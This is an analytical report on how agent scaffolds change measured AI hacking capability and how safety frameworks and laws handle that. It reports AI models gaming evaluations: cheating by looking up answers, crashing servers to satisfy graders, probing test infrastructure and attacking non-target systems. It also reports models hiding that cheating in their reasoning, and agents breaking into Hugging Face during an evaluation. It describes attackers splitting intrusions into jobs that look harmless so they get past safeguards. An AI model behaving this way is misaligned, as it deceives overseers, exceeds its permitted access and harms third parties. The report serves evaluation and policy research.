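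The most direct measurement for hacking comes from Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They gave an imaginary attacker an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The attacker could use no stronger model and no outside help. The researchers tried five ways to improve the agent:

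- run it several times on the same task
- allow more turns in each run
- have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- train the model further on its own successful runs
- have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow.

On 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF, the original agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts. The best method within the budget raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, but the best methods allowed repeated attempts. Two independent attempts, each with a 58% chance of success, would succeed at least once 82% of the time, so repetition alone could produce a gain of that size without a better scaffold. Rewriting the instructions did beat plain repetition, and needed only one extra call to the model per attempt.

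Whether the gain would carry over to a network depends on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine, from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks accounts. In the second kind, the attacker has to make most improvements beforehand. Further training on just 33 successful runs helped, and so did the redesigned workflows, but both used much more computing power for their gains. When computing power was limited, the risk therefore came mainly from targets that the attacker could reset. An attacker can rarely start again in a monitored network, so 40% is probably too high an estimate of the improvement possible there with little computing power.

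Outsiders can also find a gap that a testing team has missed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in which Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the plain-agent experiments, invited people to enter AI agents. For the first, Palisade used its own agent to choose 20 exercises, expecting AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The best ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams, or the top 13% of those that solved at least one exercise. The prize fund was $7,500.

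One team in the contest spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another team spent 17, and both solved 19 exercises. Claude Code, which Palisade entered with little more than a prompt for this kind of competition, also solved 19. Palisade's older agent solved 14. Teams could choose their own models as well as their scaffolds, so the difference of five exercises does not isolate the effect of either.

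The second competition had 62 exercises, and about two thirds of them required the agent to interact with other machines. Palisade's Claude Code set-up, which was not designed for that, solved five. The agent with 500 hours of work behind it solved 20 and finished in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. A tester who had seen only the first competition would have thought the two set-ups equally good.

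Later measurements vary widely by type of task. AISI's trends report compared models in a basic scaffold with the best outside agents on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%. Each new model in a basic scaffold had also performed worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or outside developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

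Security companies have reported large gains on models already on sale. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes a 90% improvement on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a description of a software flaw and must write an input that triggers it. Part of the gain came from changing models: the company's basic agent solved about 22% of development tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30% with GPT-5. Another part came from telling the agent how the test would check its answers, which would help an attacker only if the real target gave similar feedback. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, a test of secure programming, the same model passed 29% of the security checks in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, and 19% in Claude Code. Both companies sell security products, and neither test involves a network, but the results at least show that a performance gap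 between scaffolds can persist in a model that thousands of engineers already use.

There may be no single best scaffold. *Towards CSI* (2026) tested one model with five hacking scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, and none of the scaffolds was best on every task. A system that passed findings between different scaffolds solved 19 tasks, more than any scaffold alone. A tester who uses only the scaffold with the highest average score will therefore miss some tasks the model can do.

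The size of the gap also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an optimised scaffold lets a model do new things or only makes it succeed more often at things it could already do. On a legal classification test, a small open model with an optimised scaffold beat a model six times its size with a plain scaffold by 16 percentage points on the first attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model led by 4 points. Most of the small model's improvement came on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

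The scaffold mattered more when the model had to find information. On a question about who had produced a certain film, the original scaffold's second search only restated the question, so it never reached the right article in 128 runs. The optimised scaffold searched for the name found in the first search and answered correctly in 122 runs. An intruder on a network searches in a similar way, because each useful fact helps find others. On the hardest questions, though, the larger model still did better than the small one with the optimised scaffold.

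These figures vary too much to give a general estimate of the gap. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that a scaffold's measured effect depends on the baseline, and that almost any scaffold looks impressive compared with a baseline that allows no tools. They also found too little data over time to estimate how much room for improvement remains.

### What attackers build

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The group's automation framework split each intrusion into small jobs that looked like legitimate security testing, and people made only a few of the decisions. Most of the tools the framework controlled were ordinary open-source security programs, so the group had mainly worked on connecting them.

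The frameworks behind the recent rise in attacks reported by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also began as tools for authorised testing. A competent testing team could have built a scaffold good enough for either case. But the espionage framework was private, so testers could not have downloaded it for an evaluation.

Attackers also have an advantage over testers because they know which target they want. Their scaffold only has to work on that one network, whereas testers want to know about networks in general. Wei and colleagues describe how an attacker could gather information about a victim's systems, build a copy, and improve the agent on the copy before the real attempt.

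AISI's protocol covers attackers' elicitation skill, their computing power, and whether they know enough about hacking to write good prompts and recognise wrong answers. A test with expert prompts would overstate what novices can do, even if it were accurate for an intelligence service. To simulate novices, AISI's 2024 account suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with real inexperienced users.

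### When a test overstates a model

A scaffold can raise a test score without making the agent better at the work. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied software that improves scaffolds automatically by trying a version, reading the results and editing it. They split each gain into three parts. They measured the effect of extra computing power by giving the original scaffold as much as the improved one used. They measured the effect of shortcuts that fit only the test by removing them and seeing how far the score dropped. General improvement can account for, at most, the rest of the gain.

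| Task and model | Total gain in percentage points | Share from shortcuts | Share from extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | 51.4 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Software repair, Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Software repair, Qwen3-30B | 33.3 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

In the 21 cases with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. In the household chores, the improved scaffold for the smallest model had become a 503-line program with a built-in list of where objects usually are, and it completed every development task without calling the model. A test with such a scaffold measures a program written by the optimiser, which was a much stronger model.

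Separate test tasks catch some of this. In five of the 21 cases, the improved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks from the same benchmark. Ding and colleagues had found no shortcut in two of those five, so looking for shortcuts does not replace testing on new tasks. A scaffold may also pass new tasks from the same benchmark and still fail elsewhere, because those tasks can share the benchmark's quirks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) similarly found that a scaffold improved on three system-optimisation tasks also helped with other tasks of that type, and with a different model, but gave no clear gain on unrelated research tasks.

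None of these benchmarks involved hacking, and people who improve a scaffold by hand may be less likely to write shortcuts. But the results make it even less certain how much of Incalmo's gain would carry over to networks whose flaws its builders did not choose.

The agent can also produce a false success by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports attempts to cheat in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, by every model it checked. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without prompting from AISI, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

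The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI staff read the transcripts by hand to remove successful cheating from published results. The reported rates may be too low because they come from an automated monitor that can miss cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

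In one case, AISI accidentally set the model an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. The run provided no useful evidence about the task, but it does show some of what the model will try when it is stuck.

Testers can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the cheating. Testers therefore have to inspect the models' actions, which delays results that a developer may want before release. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

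Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, for successful cheating. Agents had looked up answers online in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records. In at least 4.8% of the records from an internal set of tasks about exploiting known flaws, agents had crashed the server instead of using the flaw, and the automatic grader had accepted it. Hamin and Edelman recommend clearer rules, fewer loopholes and a review of the transcripts.

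Some remedies for cheating make elicitation worse. Without internet access, a model can't look up the solution to an exercise, but it also can't look up a flaw or download a tool, as a real attacker would, so the test may understate the model's capability. Leaving access on carries its own risk, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed.

### Bounties, margins and retesting

Paying outsiders for better scaffolds can help narrow the gap. UK AISI launched a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds in November 2024, according to its *Blog*. Petrov and Volkov recommend competitions as a cheap complement to in-house work. Their first competition supports this recommendation, since it corrected Palisade's own forecast at a cost of $7,500.

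A bounty tests only the scaffolds that people choose to enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted, though another start-up joined uninvited. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies already have customers or other credentials and gain little from a public ranking. People who build attack scaffolds for crime or espionage have even less reason to enter. To run a bounty before release, the developer would also have to give strangers access to the model, possibly with its safeguards off. Using an older model avoids that, but a scaffold that suits the older model may not suit the new one.

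A safety margin covers whatever the testers failed to find. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a version in which protective measures begin below the capability level considered dangerous. The right size for the margin is hard to choose. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the threshold is 50%. A relative margin of 40%, like the gain Wei and colleagues measured, raises the adjusted score to 42% and the model passes, but a margin of 90%, like depthfirst's gain, raises it to 57% and the model needs extra safeguards.

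Neither margin is large enough to cover the gain from Incalmo. Raising the 7.5% success rate of existing attack systems by 90% gives about 14%, while the same model with Incalmo reached 92.5%. Percentage margins work badly for low scores because a model that fails at nearly everything may need only one more tool to succeed. In such cases, the reasons for the failures are a better guide than the score. If the transcripts show a model choosing sensible targets and then writing faulty commands, testers should expect a large gain from a tool that writes the commands.

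A safety margin for untested scaffolds is separate from one for random variation between runs. Under METR's protocol, testers who want to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, or else treat the model as above it. More runs make the estimate for one scaffold more precise, but they don't show how the model would perform with a different one.

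The third remedy is to test again when something changes. AISI's 2024 account names three kinds of occasion:

- a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release
- the developer changes the system, for example by adding web search, a longer context window or a way for customers to fine-tune the model
- outsiders develop something new, such as an agent framework or a method of getting round safeguards.

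Retesting a model with a new framework measures the framework's effect instead of forecasting it, and AISI could repeat its quick automated tests within days. But AISI has low confidence that those tests show a model's most advanced capabilities, so a new framework might make little difference in them and a large difference in a longer test. For example, ARTEMIS barely beat a simpler scaffold on the exercises but far outscored it on the university network. New frameworks also appear constantly, and someone has to decide which ones justify several weeks of work.

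Testers don't retest models when a group builds a private framework, because nobody outside the group knows about it until an attack comes to light. Any retest after that is part of investigating the attack.

### What an inability argument assumes

A developer may want to show that its model needs no special safeguards because the model cannot carry out a serious attack. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published by AISI in November 2024, provides a template for arguing that a model lacks the necessary hacking ability. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The developer identifies ways the model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, defines the test settings, and connects the results to the claim.

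The scaffold enters at the settings, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The Incalmo study provides an illustration:

| Step in the argument | With a command line | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | An intruder steals a company's customer data | The same |
| Stand-in task | The simulated Equifax network | The same |
| Setting | Claude Sonnet 3.5 with standard security tools | Claude Sonnet 3.5 with an attack toolkit |
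| Result | It never scanned the network | It took data from all 48 databases |
| Conclusion | The model appears incapable | The inability claim fails |

Both conclusions follow from their results, and the model is the same in each. The first column supports a general claim of inability only with the added premise that no scaffold the intruder could plausibly obtain would do much better. That premise is far harder to establish than the test result, because a single counterexample would disprove it. The testers' declaration, an outside team's failure to improve the score, and a safety margin are evidence for the premise, but none proves it.

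The premise is easier to defend for a narrower claim. A developer could argue that novices with public tools cannot use the model to break into a company, and then test the public tools that exist. The argument would need an expiry date or a list of events that would trigger a review, since a new toolkit could put the same attack within a novice's reach. A claim about intelligence services would also have to cover private scaffolds, which outside testers cannot examine.

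Missing the best scaffold also matters less when a model is far below the danger threshold. METR gave a deliberately cautious example in its protocol. If a model's overall score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, METR thought the model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after some further scaling. A scaffold the testers had missed would have had to improve such a model a great deal to make it dangerous. The leading models are no longer that far below the threshold, even on AISI's lower estimate of about two hours for hacking tasks.

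Developers can no longer credibly claim that these models are broadly unable to hack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol, with its safeguards off, found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. It also completed seven of 11 multi-stage scenarios at least once. Developers have to base their safety arguments on safeguards, access controls and monitoring instead.

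Inability arguments remain relevant for smaller models and for specific attacks. A developer could cite GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's elite challenges as evidence that it cannot break the best-protected products. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know how hard anyone had tried to find a better scaffold.

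## How current thresholds and laws treat scaffolds

A developer that calls a model safe has to show that it falls below some threshold. Developers have written most of the current thresholds themselves, in published frontier AI frameworks that name the most serious risks, set capability thresholds, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for these threats are hard to set and evaluate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A company's choice of scaffold can therefore have legal consequences.

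### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets. It can reach Critical in two ways:

- A "tool-augmented model" can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
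- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Only the first condition mentions tools, but the second assumes them too, because a bare model cannot carry out an attack.

OpenAI has not used the phrase "tool-augmented model" consistently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the rating of GPT-6 Astra, shortens it to "model" when restating the first condition. It also says that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access", so the change looks like a simplification rather than a new standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, keeps "tool-augmented model" in its highest cyber tier. The wording may soon change again, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting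 the Preparedness Framework in August, though the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually specific about elicitation. Its tests are meant to approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get out of the AI model. Testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning, since attackers could do the same. But the framework sets no budget in tokens or dollars, so two teams could both follow these instructions and test with very different budgets.

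OpenAI decides separately whether it may release a model rated High or Critical. It considers how harm could occur in the planned deployment, how well the safeguards work, and what risk remains. Restricting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard. OpenAI therefore uses a well-scaffolded model to judge how dangerous the model could be, but bases the release decision on the system it plans to deploy.

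### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a stated budget

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for hacking. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. All four refer to "AI systems", but this probably does not mean that Anthropic has chosen to judge scaffolded systems, because the threshold for new biological weapons, for example, also describes what a team could do "using the model".

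The sabotage threshold does depend on deployment. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model deployed without that access would not meet it. A cyber threshold could similarly depend on the networks and tools an agent can reach.

Anthropic deals with hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence and sorts model capabilities into tiers. In the scaling policy itself, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so the policy's thresholds name no scaffold or token budget.

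An earlier review shows how hard it is to test both often and well. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. In response, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval gives staff more time to build a good scaffold, but it also lets outsiders publish a better one before the next test.

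METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve company policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025). A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. The company's testers try to equip the model with scaffolding that resembles the systems people are likely to build with it. "Likely" is a weaker standard than OpenAI's "best available", because the best attack scaffold may be one that few people will use. Google DeepMind does not set a token budget either.

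METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a budget in its example cyber threshold. METR wrote the template for developers that have to comply with European rules, and does not present it as its own recommendation. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches an example cyber tier if, after elicitation, it can solve half of the challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, at a cost no higher than roughly what the human experts would charge.

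If human labour costs $100 an hour, METR's example allows about $800 per challenge, whereas AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average. By AISI's estimates, leading models would probably reach METR's tier with 50 million tokens, but a tester who used the usual cap of 2.5 million might have concluded that they fell short. Tying the budget to the cost of human labour would rule out tests with the lower cap.

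### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between models and AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, so an agent with its scaffold is a system. But the Act's duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, fall on the provider of the model. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

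The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives the details. It comes close to requiring tests with an attacker's tools. Signatories must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. They must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, including similar scaffolding and tools.

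The right scaffold therefore depends on the attacker. If the attacker is a criminal group with public tools, a test with only a plain command line would be inadequate once those tools included something like Incalmo. The Code lists computing power during a task among the things testers should adjust, but does not specify an amount.

Under European Commission guidelines quoted by METR, providers must also assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life, including after release. Under METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, a developer repeats the full assessment when the model's capabilities, its tools, or the assumptions behind accepting the risk change materially. The developer also repeats it at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. During development,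 the developer runs a lighter evaluation before giving a model new tools.

### California, New York and the proposals in Congress

California's SB 53 sets no cyber threshold of its own. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the larger developers of these models to publish a framework with their own thresholds. According to a summary of the main duties by Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must publish a report before they deploy a powerful new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and keep the commitments in their frameworks or face financial penalties.

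The developer therefore largely decides which scaffold is relevant under SB 53. OpenAI's framework for the law includes a "tool-augmented model" in its top tier and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A promise to test only in a fixed, simple set-up would be easier to keep, so penalties for broken commitments may discourage companies from making ambitious ones about elicitation.

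SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion could matter for attack toolkits such as Incalmo, where the model's contribution might not count as material if a simple program could have made the same choices.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both laws leave the choice of scaffold mostly to the developer.

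*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Each regulator would need a rule about scaffolds and budgets, because a government test can underestimate a model as easily as a company's test can.

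The table compares the texts in force, along with the RAISE Act.

| Text | Unit judged | Scaffold assumed | Budget stated | Retesting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Model with tools, then the deployment with its safeguards | Best available at the time | No figure; highest-capability settings | When OpenAI changes a deployment significantly; otherwise "as needed" |
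| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "AI systems", with no cyber threshold | None named | None | Risk report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Model | One that resembles likely systems | None | Regular, with no fixed interval |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model, tested under realistic conditions of use and misuse | At least what relevant attackers could use | No figure | After material changes, and about every six months for the most capable models |
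| California, SB 53 | Model, under the developer's own thresholds | The developer decides | None | As promised in the framework; new report for a substantially modified model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | None | As in California |

### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had, and two days later it released the model with additional safeguards.

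The evidence came from several set-ups. In one automated test, OpenAI gave Astra known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra got full marks, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI notes that these results are for Astra with the access it gives selected defenders, not the default public configuration.

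The most direct evidence came from the expert-led tests in Codex. Human experts supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

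Apart from Codex, Astra had only standard tools for researching flaws. The rating therefore did not depend on a specialised attack toolkit like Incalmo, but it did depend on much more than a bare model. Judging a different unit could have changed the result:

| Unit judged | Evidence | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | It can write an exploit but cannot run or test it | Below Critical |
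| Model in Irregular's tests, without internet access | It solved 86 of 226 challenges but broke no fully hardened target | Uncertain |
| Model in Codex with web access and subagents | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |
| Model in the best possible attack scaffold | No test, but presumably at least as capable as in Codex | Critical |
| Default public product | Refusals, filters and monitoring restrict misuse | Probably below Critical while they work |

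Irregular's results might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI's agents had web access and worked for many hours in parallel, whereas Irregular's had no internet access. The targets might also explain the difference, since the two groups may have meant different things by "hardened". Nobody has published a test of Astra on the same targets in both set-ups.

The rating also involved judgement. OpenAI's threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but its account of the expert-led tests describes one browser and one operating system. Irregular found more unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases, though not in fully hardened targets. OpenAI's rules allow it to weigh all the evidence together, and the tests that AISI published in December, with Astra's safeguards switched off, later supported the rating. But someone who read "many" more strictly could have rated Astra High on the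 evidence available in September.

For the default public product, refusals alone would not justify a lower rating. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses filters to check conversations and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts. A rating of the deployed product would have to measure how well the refusals, filters and account rules work together.

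A rating of the deployed product would also have come too late for some of the measures OpenAI took. Under its framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if nobody outside the company will ever use it. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, isolated them more strictly, and monitored every internal run in which Astra used tools. It had reason to worry about internal use, because agents running another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation that involved no malicious user.

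### When a stranger publishes a better scaffold

Suppose a developer tests a model with the best tools available, finds a success rate of 20%, and releases it under a rule with a threshold of 40%. A year later, an unrelated researcher publishes a toolkit that raises the rate to 50%, which puts the model over the threshold even though the developer has changed nothing and its original test was sound.

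OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment when OpenAI itself introduces a new frontier model, an agent that advances the state of the art, a major change to a deployment, or an update with unexpected gains. A toolkit built by an outsider falls under a looser promise to monitor elicitation techniques and reassess "as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide whether the toolkit is important enough to reassess.

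Anthropic's risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models, so it might take up to six months before a report covers the toolkit. Anthropic also publishes updates between reports when a model is significantly more capable, but a better scaffold doesn't trigger an update. The policy has no cyber threshold, so any specific duty to act on a hacking toolkit would have to come from Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

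The EU rules are the clearest on this question. If the provider accepted the risk because no available tool could raise the success rate above 40%, the toolkit shows that assumption is wrong, and the provider has to reassess the model. These duties do not pass to the toolkit's author. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses at least roughly a third of the computing power used for the original training, and writing a toolkit uses no training compute.

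In California, the toolkit would not by itself require a new report, because the developer has not deployed a new or substantially modified model. The developer would have to conduct a review if its framework promised one in such cases. Otherwise, the state might first learn of the problem from an incident report after someone had used the toolkit to cause serious harm.

None of these rules requires the toolkit's author to test how it affects existing models' capabilities. Computer crime laws apply to people who use it in an attack, but many toolkits began as aids for authorised security testing. Requiring every author to test every model would be impractical, particularly for academics and small companies. The model's developer is better placed to run the tests, but it needs a way to learn that the toolkit exists.

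A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can respond within hours by blocking the toolkit's requests, requiring proof of identity for certain work, or withdrawing access. To catch attacks that users split into harmless-looking jobs, OpenAI assesses risk over whole operations and campaigns, including steps spread across several sessions, accounts and products. It can assess only the steps that pass through its own services.

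Once the weights are released, the developer can do little more than publish a warning. The AI Act lets the Commission demand that a provider withdraw a model from the market, which would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use. Companies that rent out access to the model could block the toolkit, but the testing duties described above apply to the developer, not to them.

The duty that applies before release is therefore the most useful one for released weights. OpenAI's rules call for a new assessment, including tests with fine-tuning, when it decides to release an existing model's weights. But none of these texts specifies how much the developer should allow for later scaffolds, and in this example the toolkit more than doubled the success rate.

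A toolkit for one company's model could also affect safeguards at another. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. It is unclear whether this provision applies when the competitor released a weaker model and a third party's toolkit made it dangerous.

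### Training compute as a first filter

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, argues that this misses capability that people add after training. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, although its developers used only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train it. That is 35% of the EU's threshold and 3.5% of California's.

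One of Caparelli Piochi's examples is a hacking agent built on a model below the compute threshold. The model appears safe when tested alone with an ordinary budget. With web search and code execution, the agent maps possible ways into a system, tries attacks, and looks up newly published flaws. A regulator that looked only at the training run would have no reason to examine the agent.

Adding the compute used in an attack to the training total would not solve the problem, because an amount large enough to change the attack's outcome is far too small to affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold based on training. A common estimate is two operations per token for each parameter a model uses, and DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. Processing 100 million tokens, AISI's limit on its cyber ranges, would therefore take about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around two millionths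 of the compute used to train the model.

Caparelli Piochi instead proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set and test dangerous capabilities at that level. This would expose models that look safe only because the test was short. However, the declared budget covers a single call to the model, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one attack, so the test would also need a limit for the whole operation. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi suggests publishing the information alongside the model, since the provider cannot control how much compute other people use.

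The main reply is that training compute only has to identify the models that deserve closer examination. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes using it this way. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test their models and submit them to independent evaluation. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, and the figure does not change with the scaffold. A compute threshold also spares small companies from expensive tests of models that are unlikely to be dangerous.

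This justifies using training compute to decide which models to test first, but not ignoring every model below the threshold. In the Incalmo experiments, small models with the toolkit outperformed large models without it, and a filter based on size would tend to select the large ones. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and the Commission may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. But someone first has to discover that a small model and a new scaffold are dangerous together, and if the weights are public, an attacker may find this out before the Commission does.
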